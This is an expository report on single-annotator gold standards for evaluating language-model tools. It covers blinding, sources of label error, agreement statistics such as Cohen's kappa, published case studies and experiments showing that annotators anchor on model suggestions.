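# Single-annotator gold standards for evaluating language-model tools

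## What a single-annotator gold standard is and what it measures

A single-annotator gold standard is a set of labels that one person has assigned and that researchers treat as the correct answers when they score software. Suppose a retailer uses a language model to sort complaint letters into five categories (delivery, product fault, billing, staff conduct and other). To test the tool, the retailer asks one employee to sort 500 of the letters into the same categories without seeing the tool's labels. The tool's label matches the employee's for 430 letters, so the tool scores 86%. This score measures the tool's agreement with that employee, and it reflects the tool's accuracy only to the extent that her labels are correct.

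Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed studies that use language models to measure things in text, and found that the most common way to check the models was to compare their output with gold-standard labels (22 papers, covering 39 tasks). Gold labels stand in for the "ground truth", the true value of whatever the label should capture. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need annotation if the ground truth were already available for every item.

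The annotator assigns the labels, choosing each one from a fixed list of categories called the taxonomy. Category names alone often don't show which label fits, so a careful project adds a codebook of written definitions, rules and examples for applying the taxonomy. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested how well models extract structured facts from research articles. One of the three, a doctoral researcher, labelled all 52 articles. The codebook defined each kind of fact and gave criteria for what to include and exclude, worked examples, and rules for recording awkward cases, such as a sample size that an article reports separately for each subgroup.

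Blind annotation means labelling without seeing the evaluated tool's output. The tool must not have access to the gold labels either. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) tells researchers to keep those labels out of the tool's prompts and training data, because a tool that has had access to the answers will score too well.

### Labelling the input, grading the output

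The retailer's employee did input labelling, which means that she labelled the source material and someone then compared the tool's output with her labels. In output grading, the annotator judges the tool's output directly. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of output grading, in which the grader either rates one output for a property such as helpfulness or says which of two outputs is better. Researchers often collect such grades to check an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs.

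A single study can contain both, and readers can easily credit one with checks done on the other. Tan and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide whether a model's answer matched the gold label, since "USA" and "United States" should count as a match. Two outside annotators then graded 100 of these pairs without seeing the judge's decisions, and they agreed with each other on 93%. This is reassuring about the matching, but as Tan and colleagues say, it is not evidence about the gold labels, because the outside annotators never labelled the articles.

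When annotators label inputs, "blind" means that they cannot see the tool's answer. The annotation for *CroissantMiner*, a system that extracts descriptions of datasets from research papers, was not blind. According to *CroissantMiner* (2026), a language model filled in the values first, and annotators then checked each value against the source paper. They rated the value fully correct in 83.4% of ratings and supplied a correction in 12.1%. The corrections show that people were reading, as *CroissantMiner* argues. But the figures don't measure how often annotators would have written something else if the field had been empty.

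Someone grading an output has to see it, so blinding means hiding which system produced it, how an automatic judge scored it, and what the researchers hope to find. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), annotators did not see the model's identity, the source dataset's name, the reference answer or the judge's label. *RITE* (2026) tests how shopping agents (models that carry out tasks by calling other software) cope with faulty tool results. In the first of two stages, its annotators graded 100 agent runs blind, and the interface locked those grades before revealing the automatic ones.

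It is harder to blind annotators to the results a researcher expects than to a tool's output. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and other bodies, recommends blinding them to both. An annotator who built the tool can hardly be blind to the expected results, since she already knows how it tends to behave. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) came closer to meeting the recommendation. Its annotator graded 30 records of agent runs without having seen the predictions of the classifier under test, helped build it or read the paper, and became a co-author only afterwards.

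A gold standard can also stop being blind to model output after the labelling is finished. In another part of the same project, Ye and Lin corrected three gold values after model runs exposed discrepancies. The source documents supported the models' values each time, so the corrections were sound. But, as Ye and Lin acknowledge, any curator's error that the models shared would have stayed in the gold standard.

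### Four ways a label can depend on who gave it

One letter to the retailer reads, "My kettle came nine days late and the lid is cracked. I want my money back." The codebook requires the annotator to label the main complaint, and to put transit damage under delivery and manufacturing defects under product fault.

A slip is a label the annotator would correct on a second look. For example, she might decide on "product fault" but accidentally select "billing", the next entry in the menu.

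Drift is a gradual change in how an annotator applies the same codebook. In the first week, she files a complaint about a cracked kettle lid under delivery because she assumes the lid broke in transit. By the third week, she has read forty letters about this kettle's lids and files the same complaint under product fault. She may not have noticed the change. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, observed a broadly similar shift in an expert reader of Sumerian myths, who months later divided the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently.

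An annotator's personal reading of an instruction is stable. Suppose an employee has to label a customer's letter by its main complaint. The employee takes "main complaint" to mean whatever the customer mentions first, and chooses "delivery". An equally competent colleague takes it to mean whatever the customer wants put right, and chooses "billing". Each would give the same answer tomorrow. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds such habits in real data from four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the four, one used "neutral" the most and another used "contradiction" the most.

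Item ambiguity comes from the material and the rules together. Nothing in the letter shows whether the lid cracked in the factory or in the van, so delivery and product fault are both defensible categories. The annotator still has to pick one, and the gold standard records only that choice. Guerdan and colleagues treat this forced choice as a source of variation separate from carelessness and from real differences of interpretation. Harvey and colleagues would also distinguish a gap in the codebook, which a new rule about cracked lids would fix, from information missing from the letter, which no rule can supply.

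The sources mix in practice, and an ambiguous letter leaves the most room for a personal reading, but they are still worth separating because their effects differ as the number of labelled letters grows. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, caused by passing inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, caused by things like an unclear codebook or an annotator's stable bias. Slips push labels in different directions, while a personal reading pushes the labels of all similar letters the same way, so labelling another thousand letters only repeats it.

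Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put much of this into a formula. When annotator *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, the error is

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is anything specific to that occasion. σ includes slips and would also include drift, which has no term of its own. For tasks where people can defensibly disagree about the right answer, the model adds a fourth term, δ_ij, for how this annotator interprets this item.

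Chew and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the 500 sentence pairs just mentioned, counting a label as an error when it differed from the consensus. Errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between annotators (0.30), and least between occasions (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but this figure needs care because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to identify which items were ambiguous. Four annotators are also too few to give a reliable estimate of how much people differ. Still, the ordering suggests that hard items are at least as plausible a source of error as careless annotators.

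### Reliability and validity

Reliability asks whether the label would come out the same again. Validity asks whether it captures what the evaluation is about.

An employee who always labels the first complaint is highly reliable, but her labels are poor if the retailer wants to know what to fix, because customers do not list their grievances in order of importance. A second employee with the same habit would agree with her, but the labels would be no more useful. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) makes this point about human coders, who can agree consistently on the wrong thing, and Harvey and colleagues call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity.

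Software can rate documents consistently and still may not measure what it is meant to measure. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model rated documents on several qualities, including how much concern about safety they expressed. Five separate runs were almost perfectly consistent, at 0.994 to 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This did not establish whether the ratings measured the same concern that surveys measure, which the study treats as a separate question with its own tests.

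Whether validity can exist without reliability is more contentious. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) follows the tradition in content analysis that makes reliability a prerequisite for validity. This seems right for a single label, since nobody should rely on one that a second look could easily reverse, but it is too strict for totals. An employee who understands exactly what the retailer wants but often makes mistakes may still get the share of delivery complaints about right if her mistakes cancel out. Two annotators can also give different but valid labels to an ambiguous letter.

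Validity also has several parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists content validity (whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of the concept) and convergent validity (whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept), among others. If the retailer cares about safety, a taxonomy with no category for dangerous products lacks content validity, however diligent the annotator. Comparing a tool with gold labels tests convergent validity, and the test is only as good as the labels.

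### Scores, and agreement beyond chance

The share of matches is the simplest score, but it can mislead when the category of interest is rare. Suppose the retailer wants to know which of 100 letters report a safety hazard. Precision is the share of the tool's "yes" letters that the gold standard also marks "yes". Recall is the share of the gold standard's "yes" letters that the tool also marks "yes". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low.

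Two annotators can be compared in a similar spirit. Imagine that a colleague labels the same 100 letters independently:

| | Colleague: yes | Colleague: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Employee: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They give the same label to 90 letters, so their raw agreement is 0.90. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

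κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator says "yes" to a tenth of the letters. If they did so at random, both would say "yes" 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time and both would say "no" 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

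Kappa is 0.44, well below the raw agreement of 0.90, because raw agreement includes the 85 easy letters in which neither annotator saw a hazard. At least one annotator saw a hazard in the other 15, and they agreed on only 5 of those. An annotator who marked every letter "no" without reading any would still match the colleague on 90 letters, with a kappa of 0. If hazards had been common, with 45 shared "yes" labels, 45 shared "no" labels and the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.90 but kappa would be 0.80. If the tool took the colleague's place in the table, 90% of its answers would match the annotator's, but its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5.

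Kappa can be near zero even when raters agree on most labels, if almost all the labels fall into one class. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was 0.067 because nearly everything fell into the "correct" class. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items. They agreed on 90.4%, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.011.

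Kappa can be low even for skilled raters when almost every item belongs to one class, so these raters were not necessarily guessing. For this reason, some researchers report other coefficients alongside kappa. *BanTMedQA* reports one of these, AC1, at 0.894. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label at random, if they share the same skew toward one label. It recommends checking agreement on the "yes" and "no" labels separately. That seems better, since no single coefficient can make up for having only five or ten rare cases.

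All of these coefficients need a second set of human labels, which a single-annotator gold standard lacks, so nobody can compute inter-annotator agreement for it. Agreement between the annotator and the tool measures how closely the tool matches that one person, not whether another person would assign the same labels. Ye and Lin's annotator and their classifier agreed on 24 of the 27 runs that the annotator felt able to judge (88.9%, against 71.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.61). In the other three, the annotator saw a problem and the classifier did not. Ye and Lin count these as the classifier's misses, which is reasonable, but a second annotator might have agreed with the classifier on one of them. They concede that a single annotator "remains a real limit" even when that person is independent.

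Dubois and colleagues accept a single careful annotator for objective features and ask for several when the feature is subjective. But a feature can be less objective than it looks, and the usual warning is disagreement between annotators, which a single annotator cannot reveal. In their own example, one researcher working alone labelled agent transcripts for refusals, on the ground that refusal is relatively objective. When the team reviewed the results, it found agents that gave up and declared the task unsolvable, and it had to widen the definition of an indirect refusal to cover them.

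Pairwise kappas among the four annotators of the sentence pairs ran from 0.31 to 0.41, according to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. If the project had hired only the annotator who favoured "contradiction", the dataset would have had more pairs labelled "contradiction", and nothing in it would have looked wrong. Asking that person to label everything again could have exposed slips and drift, but a stable personal reading would have produced the same labels both times.

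## How the labels are built and checked in published studies

If an annotator interprets the task in a personal but consistent way, the labels alone won't reveal it, so anyone judging a single-annotator gold standard has to look at how the annotator worked. Researchers differ widely in how much of this they describe.

### One annotator and 52 articles

Tan and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts. Their 52 articles come from five disciplines, with nine to eleven from each, and cover subjects as varied as hotel energy use, eye health and burnout. The models had to report what each study examined, where it took place and its sample size, as well as which variables it related to each other, the statistical method it used and the strength of the relationships. The first author alone recorded the correct answers for the articles, which together report 1,178 effect sizes (measures of how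 strongly two variables are related, such as correlation coefficients).

Tan and colleagues used a schema, a fixed list of fields to fill in for every article, instead of a taxonomy because the annotator took values from the text rather than choosing from a list of categories. They adapted the schema from earlier templates, including one for research on drought stress in plants. They removed subject-specific details, kept what recurs across quantitative research, and used the same fields with the same meanings in all five disciplines. This keeps the labels comparable, but one definition of "study population" has to cover hotels, patients and crops.

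The codebook contained definitions, criteria and examples, along with normalization rules for each field so that the annotator would write the same fact in one standard form. One rule covered units that an article includes in a variable's name. The questions given to the models illustrate the decisions involved. Models had to give the final sample size analysed, so the right answer for a study that recruited 500 people and analysed 430 is 430. They could name a location only if the article stated it.

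The annotator first labelled a few articles from each discipline as a pilot. The pilot turned up cases that the codebook did not settle, such as the different ways disciplines report effect sizes. The authors discussed these cases and added the resulting rules to the codebook before the main round began.

Tan and colleagues describe other people influencing the labels only during the pilot, which could only deal with problems that someone noticed. If a case looked clear to the annotator but a colleague would have read it differently, nobody had a reason to raise it. A pilot with two annotators finds such cases by comparing their labels, and their level of agreement helps show when the codebook is ready. A lone annotator has no comparable signal. *Clinical Concept Extraction* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a review of software that finds medical facts in patient records, describes a project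 in which two people labelled 15 documents for training and to build a consensus. They then labelled 30 new ones, measured their agreement, and repeated the process until agreement reached 0.85.

To limit fatigue, Tan's annotator worked in batches over several weeks, one discipline at a time. That probably reduced slips, but it gave the annotator's standards more time to drift, and the order of work makes drift hard to spot. If the annotator became stricter between the first batch and the last, models would seem to do better in one discipline than in another. Mixing the disciplines within each batch would have avoided this, but the annotator would have had to switch more often between unfamiliar reporting styles.

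The annotator then went through every article a second time, checking each recorded value against the source text. This is a good way to catch mistyped numbers, but it is less suited to finding associations the annotator overlooked the first time, because those have no record to check. A model that found an overlooked association would lose precision for a correct answer. The second pass doesn't measure self-agreement, because the annotator could see the first set of labels, and Tan and colleagues do not report how many values changed.

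They released the gold labels, the questions, the prompts, the code and an identifier for each article. Copyright prevented them from sharing the articles, but anyone with access to a university library could collect a few and label them again. This is the safeguard most likely to expose an annotator's personal reading, but it works only if someone does the relabeling. The list of released materials does not mention the codebook. Without it, a second annotator who disagreed with a label could not easily tell whether the first had made a mistake or followed a rule.

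Tan and colleagues also do not state that the annotator was blind to model output. The annotator designed the schema and the questions, built the extraction and scoring software, and ran the experiments, and so had plenty of opportunity to see what models typically answer. An earlier conference paper from the project used the same articles with older models. If the labels date from that time and have not changed since, the newer models' answers cannot have influenced them, though the older models' answers might have. Tan and colleagues do not give the order of events. A reader therefore cannot rule out that model output influenced the labels, though none of this shows that it did.

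### What the outside annotators checked

Two outside annotators compared models' answers with the gold labels in 100 pairs and agreed on 93% of them (kappa 0.906). They chose among four verdicts for each pair: the answer matches the gold label exactly, gives more detail, gives less detail, or does not match. The pairs covered the LLM judge's four verdicts in about equal numbers, so two people choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time, and (0.93 − 0.25) / 0.75 gives a kappa of about 0.91. Where the annotators agreed with each other, the LLM judge gave the same verdict in 85% of cases (kappa 0.80).

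Gold labels can contain errors even when agreement is this high. Suppose the annotator misread a table and recorded one article's sample size as 412, when the true figure is 389. If a model answers 389, both outside annotators and a good judge would correctly say that its answer does not match the gold label. The model would lose credit for a correct answer even though they all agreed.

The verdicts do help show how much scores depend on the annotator's wording. For questions that asked models to pair a study's population with its sample size, its location or both, Tan and colleagues report an average F1 (scaled from 0 to 100) of 20.7 when only exact matches counted. It rose to 42.7 when they also accepted answers with more detail than the gold label, and to 71.3 when they accepted answers with less. So a large part of the apparent error came from differences in the level of detail. If one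 annotator records "children aged 5–18 years" and another records "children", both may be right, but an answer that exactly matches one label will not exactly match the other.

Most of the study's main results use the middle standard, under which a model loses credit for leaving out detail but not for adding it. Every model will therefore score higher against an annotator who habitually writes short descriptions than against one who writes long ones.

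Questions that require an exact count are even more sensitive to the annotator's judgment. One asks how many different variables appear across all the articles in a discipline, and for the hotel studies the gold answer is 126. If the annotator had treated one more pair of names as the same variable, the gold answer would be 125, and a model that answered 126 would be marked wrong. Models gave the right final answer to only 2.3% of the questions about variables and methods. Tan and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate in the total. That surely explains most of the failures, since the models' intermediate lists were only about half right (an F1 of 51.0). But even a model that extracted everything well would have had to agree with the annotator about which names refer to the same variable.

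Tan and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out annotator fatigue over the large number of values, or idiosyncratic normalization choices where disciplines report their results differently. They consider one annotator workable because the task is mostly factual, but cite earlier research on systematic reviews that found more errors when one person extracted the data than when two did. They advise treating the absolute scores with caution and expect comparisons between models to be less affected.

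The annotator described as an expert is the first author, who works in computer science and specializes in extracting information from scientific text. This training is relevant to applying a schema consistently, but it helps less in deciding whether two measurements in an ophthalmology paper are the same variable.

### When the account is one sentence long

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts: ambition, envy, investigation and democracy. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the text the model is processing involves a particular concept. Training and testing the probes required thousands of short passages, each labelled for whether the concept was present.

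A language model wrote the passages in pairs, one meant to contain the concept and one meant not to. Because the writer did not always follow its instructions, the researchers prompted the same language model to act as a classifier and relabel every passage. People then labelled several hundred passages for each concept, and their labels served as the gold standard for the classifier. Two concepts had four annotators each, and two had one:

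| Concept | Annotators | Passages labelled by hand | Passages kept | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Classifier's accuracy | Passages in the final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 4 | 397 | 360 | 0.75 | 98% | 11,854 |
| Envy | 4 | 500 | 471 | 0.75 | 93% | 15,350 |
| Investigation | 1 | 500 | 500 | none | 92% | 8,296 |
| Democracy | 1 | 600 | 600 | none | 92% | 10,270 |

Fleiss' kappa is a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two annotators.

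Abdelwahab and colleagues describe the hand labelling for investigation and democracy in one sentence, which gives the number of annotators and passages. They published a definition of each concept, refined over two or three rounds of independently labelling trial examples. They do not explain why these two concepts had one annotator when the others had four, or say whether that person looked at any passage twice or knew which of the language model's passages were intended to contain the concept. They note only that students, not expert linguists, did the labelling across the study.

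More documentation would have been useful here than in Tan's study, because the concepts are more open to interpretation than a sample size. The dataset labels "A solution was at last discovered, amid hypotheses and failed trials" as an example of investigation, which the definition describes as a systematic process of inquiry. It labels a passage about a governor whose team had given up its old campaign methods as unrelated to democracy, although the definition includes government through elected representatives. A careful person could defend the opposite label in either case.

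Having four annotators also let the researchers remove passages on which the four were too divided or too unsure. They removed 37 of the 397 passages for ambition and 29 of the 500 for envy. With one annotator, they had no disagreements to go by and kept all 1,100 passages. The classifier scored 98% on ambition after the most contested passages were removed and 92% on investigation with none removed, so the accuracy figures are hard to compare across concepts.

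An accuracy of 92% also means that the classifier and the annotator gave different labels to about 40 passages on investigation and 48 on democracy. As in Ye and Lin's study, all of these count as the classifier's errors, though some may have been the annotator's.

The researchers revised the classifier's prompt until its accuracy on the hand-labelled passages passed 90%, which pushes the classifier towards the annotator's own understanding of the concept. The classifier then labelled more than 18,000 passages for the two concepts, and the researchers trained the probes on some of those labels and tested them on others. A probe could therefore score well by reproducing one student's idea of democracy. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that some examples were quite subjective and that they do not know how much error the labelling introduced.

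### What researchers usually report

Tan's study documents more than most. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how researchers in natural language processing (the computer analysis of human language) describe their annotation. They searched the field's main publications from 2018 to 2025 for terms such as "manual annotation", found 1,603 papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks, and used a language model to extract the details of each task. On a test set of 72 tasks that people had labelled and adjudicated, the model matched the final labels about as closely as the people had matched each other, although agreement varied considerably between details.

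Most researchers report where their annotators came from (for 90.4% of tasks) and what expertise the work called for or the annotators had (86.5%). Far fewer report whether the annotators received any training (18.7%) or release guidelines that would let someone else repeat the work (34.1%). Readers need these missing details to tell a careful single annotator from a careless one. If they know only that a "domain expert" labelled 500 items, they can't tell what the expert took the categories to mean.

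Reporting has improved in most respects. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared 2018–2021 with 2022–2025 and found that the share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, and the share with reported training from 12.9% to 21.0%. But the share with a reported number of annotators per item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. Across the whole period, this number is missing for 938 tasks, or 35%. The published tables record only whether researchers reported the number, so readers can't tell from them how many tasks had one annotator per item.

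About 60% of tasks have no measure of inter-annotator agreement, based on the summed counts in those tables. Some had a single annotator, and others had several, but the researchers did not report their agreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also scored how completely each task was documented, and they sensibly did not penalize single-annotator tasks for lacking an agreement figure. A single-annotator study can therefore get a perfect documentation score even though the reliability of its labels is unknown.

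Researchers document annotation less thoroughly when they evaluate a model's output than when they build a dataset. In evaluations, they more often omit how they recruited and paid annotators, whether they trained them, and how they controlled quality. This gap persisted throughout the period, while the number of such evaluations grew sharply after 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues count building a gold standard as dataset creation, so in this report's terms, output grading is less well documented than input labelling. The difference may arise because other people will inspect and reuse a dataset, whereas a round of grading often supports a single figure in a paper.

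These percentages reflect only what researchers reported, and some annotators surely received training that nobody mentioned. But the search favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect reporting to be somewhat worse in the field at large.

Older surveys have tried to count single annotators, with mixed success. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, looked at papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts, and found 74 that used new human labels. In 37 of these, more than one person labelled at least some of the items. In three, the authors stated that there was no overlap. The other 34 didn't say, though one reported an agreement figure, so it must have had some overlap. The share with no overlap could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 49%. Geiger and colleagues thought it quite likely that the papers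 that didn't mention overlap had none, which would put the share near the top of that range. Annotator training was reported as rarely then as it is now, with details in 11 of the 74 papers.

The clinical literature gives a firmer number, but from a smaller sample. Fu and colleagues reviewed 228 studies published between 2009 and mid-2019 and found 18 articles that discussed in detail how the researchers built their gold standard. Four of the 18 (22%) used a single annotator. Ten used two annotators and an adjudicator, three used several annotators without giving the number, and one did not mention annotators. Researchers who describe their gold standard in detail probably took more care over it than most, so 22% may well be too low for clinical work as a whole. These studies all predate current language-model tools, and nobody seems to have measured how common single-annotator gold standards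 are in evaluations of those tools.

### The case for one annotator

Cost is the most obvious reason to use one annotator. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people label every paper in their test set and settle their disagreements, with a third person's help where necessary. They estimated that the staff time cost about €6,300 for 41 papers, or roughly €150 a paper. A second full set of labels for Tan's 52 articles would have required another person willing to extract more than a thousand effect sizes.

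A study may have the money for a second annotator but be unable to find one with the right expertise. Fu and colleagues cite silent brain infarcts, which are signs of an old stroke in a patient with no history of one. Doctors find them by chance on scans, and they have no diagnostic code, so researchers have to look for them in the wording of radiology reports. If a hospital can spare only one person who reads such reports well, adding a less skilled second annotator will produce plenty of disagreements, many of them due only to that annotator's lack of training.

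One annotator may also be more consistent than several who divide the work. If the retailer splits its 500 letters evenly between two employees, the gold standard mixes two personal readings, and the retailer still can't measure agreement because no letter has two labels. Consistency is useful for comparing this month's tool with last month's.

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain, who teaches engineers to evaluate AI products, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for software that analyses legal documents. The expert can listen to colleagues but has the final word on what counts as good output. Husain argues that this removes conflicts between annotators and keeps a team from stalling. If a company feels it needs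 five experts to judge one interaction, he takes that as a sign that the product is trying to do too much. He says large organizations that work across several domains or cultures may need several annotators and should then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, though he thinks one expert is often enough even there.

Fu and colleagues advise against using a single annotator because, they argue, the validity and reliability of the data then can't be measured. They are right that one person's labels can't be used to measure agreement between people, which matters most here. But a single annotator can measure self-agreement by relabelling a sample after a few weeks, and adding a second annotator would not establish validity.

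Husain would probably accept much of this, because he is writing about a different activity. *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev that grew out of courses he taught with Shreya Shankar, distinguishes product evaluations from benchmarks that compare general-purpose models, and covers only product evaluations. He also warns that the guide contains opinions about what works in most cases, not universal truths.

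The distinction matters because a company has some authority over which label is correct. If the retailer's head of customer service decides that every cracked kettle counts as a delivery complaint because the delivery team will handle the refund, that label is correct for the retailer's purposes. A colleague who disagrees is disagreeing about policy, and somebody has to settle it. Tan's annotator had no such authority over the sample size in an ophthalmology study, where the label is correct only if it matches the number of people the study analysed.

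Even inside a company, the expert has authority over standards but not facts. A lawyer can decide which contract clauses are risky enough for the software to flag, but a clause she overlooks is still in the contract. So a company that relies on one expert should still worry about slips, and about any part of the task where the right answer doesn't depend on company policy. If the expert's standard is badly off, customers will complain and the company can quickly change it, a protection that readers of a research paper lack.

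Product teams and researchers also need different things from the standard over time. Husain and Shankar expect reviewers to change their idea of good output as they read more, which they call criteria drift, and they advise against writing a detailed rubric beforehand. In their example, a support agent correctly follows the company's policy of passing refund requests to a person, and the reviewer realizes how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations. The company should take that discovery into account even if the rubric did not anticipate it.

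If an annotator changes the criteria halfway through labelling a gold standard, the early and late items follow different rules. A reasonable compromise, as in Tan's pilot, is to let the criteria change while labelling a few items, then write them down and keep to them for the rest. If they have to change again, the annotator should go back and relabel the earlier items.

A research claim needs more than a consistent standard, because readers will take "the model scored 65%" as a statement about the model, not about one person's labels. Having a second person label everything is a thorough check, but labeling a sample takes less work. Fu and colleagues found that many clinical projects had two people label only a random 30% to 60% of the documents, which was enough to estimate agreement. Even a smaller share would help. In Tan and colleagues' study, a second annotator could have used the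 codebook to label two articles from each discipline, ten in all with about 200 effect sizes. This could have shown whether the normalization choices were as idiosyncratic as Tan and colleagues feared.

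## Experiments on hiding the system's output from the annotator

A second annotator helps much less if both people have seen the tool's answers, because they will tend to keep the same ones. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a value people see first pulls their own judgement towards it. Suppose the retailer's form already shows "delivery" beside the letter about the kettle that arrived late with a cracked lid. On an empty form the employee might have chosen "product fault", but "delivery" is defensible, so she leaves it. The retailer is then scoring the tool partly against the tool's own suggestions.

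### Correcting a parser's output

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration using parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The labels give each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and how the two are related, such as subject or object. Many projects had built gold standards for this task by asking people to correct a program's output. The developers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English, defended the practice in 1993, reporting that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labeling from scratch and produced more consistent and accurate labels.

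Berzak and colleagues recruited five students, who had two months of training and long practice on similar material, and used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence they gave four of the students different jobs at random. One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another called RBG. Nobody correcting a draft knew whether a person or a program had produced it. This gave three gold standards for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each. The scores below are the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right dependency and the right relation:

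| Gold standard made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored about the same when the draft came from a person. Each scored six or seven points higher when the draft was its own output, so a researcher could have made either parser come out ahead by choosing whose output to correct. Each also gained two or three points when the draft came from the other parser, because the two parsers had some tendencies in common that the students lacked.

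The parsers might deserve their higher scores if their drafts had helped people avoid mistakes. To test this, the fifth student compared the gold standards wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the one based on a person's labels in 57% to 64% of cases. So the parsers' drafts prevented some mistakes but introduced more. The worst labels were those that only one parser had proposed and a student had left unchanged. Where both parsers had proposed the same label, the fifth student preferred the human alternative only slightly or not at all.

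Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest a hybrid, in which people correct the labels that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch. This looks sensible for producing training data cheaply, but it is riskier for scoring those same parsers, because biases they share would still raise their scores.

The human-labelled gold standard was also anchored, because one student had corrected another's draft. But that draft did not come from a system under test, so it favoured neither parser.

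### Suggestions from language models

Anchoring could have a larger effect when several labels are plausible than in grammar annotation, where people who know the detailed guidelines can often tell that a label is wrong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in an experiment with 410 paid online workers and hypotheses registered in advance. In the main part, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels proposed by the language model GPT-4, either as a line of text, as a line that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

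Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The corresponding scores for Llama 3.1 were 0.44 and 0.79.

Majority voting usually cancels out individual quirks, but all five annotators here had seen the same suggestions. When the suggestions were highlighted, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the labels all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. A reader who knew only that the annotators had agreed with one another more often would probably have judged the labels to be better.

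The difference between 0.47 and 0.79 is not all error. Someone choosing among 20 labels can overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them of it. By majority vote, unaided workers applied "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's labels as text applied it to 19. The unaided workers may have missed some good examples, or the others may have accepted a broader reading than they would have chosen themselves. Schroeder and colleagues had no blind comparison like the fifth student's in the parsing experiment, so their data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, 0.79 greatly overstates how often GPT-4 agrees with people who have not seen its answers.

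Schroeder and colleagues caution that online workers may be unusually easy to influence and that specialists might be more resistant. This matters because a single annotator is often a specialist. The parsing experiment suggests that training does not remove the effect, although its participants were students, not experts with years of experience.

Showing suggestions did not save time in this experiment. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though the longer times include answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

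Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, found that showing annotators a language model's answers saved time. Two annotators checked the model's labels for 40 Polish texts. Each text had 24 yes-or-no labels for qualities such as "joyful" or "ironic". The annotators agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers removed the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the answers for another 160 texts.

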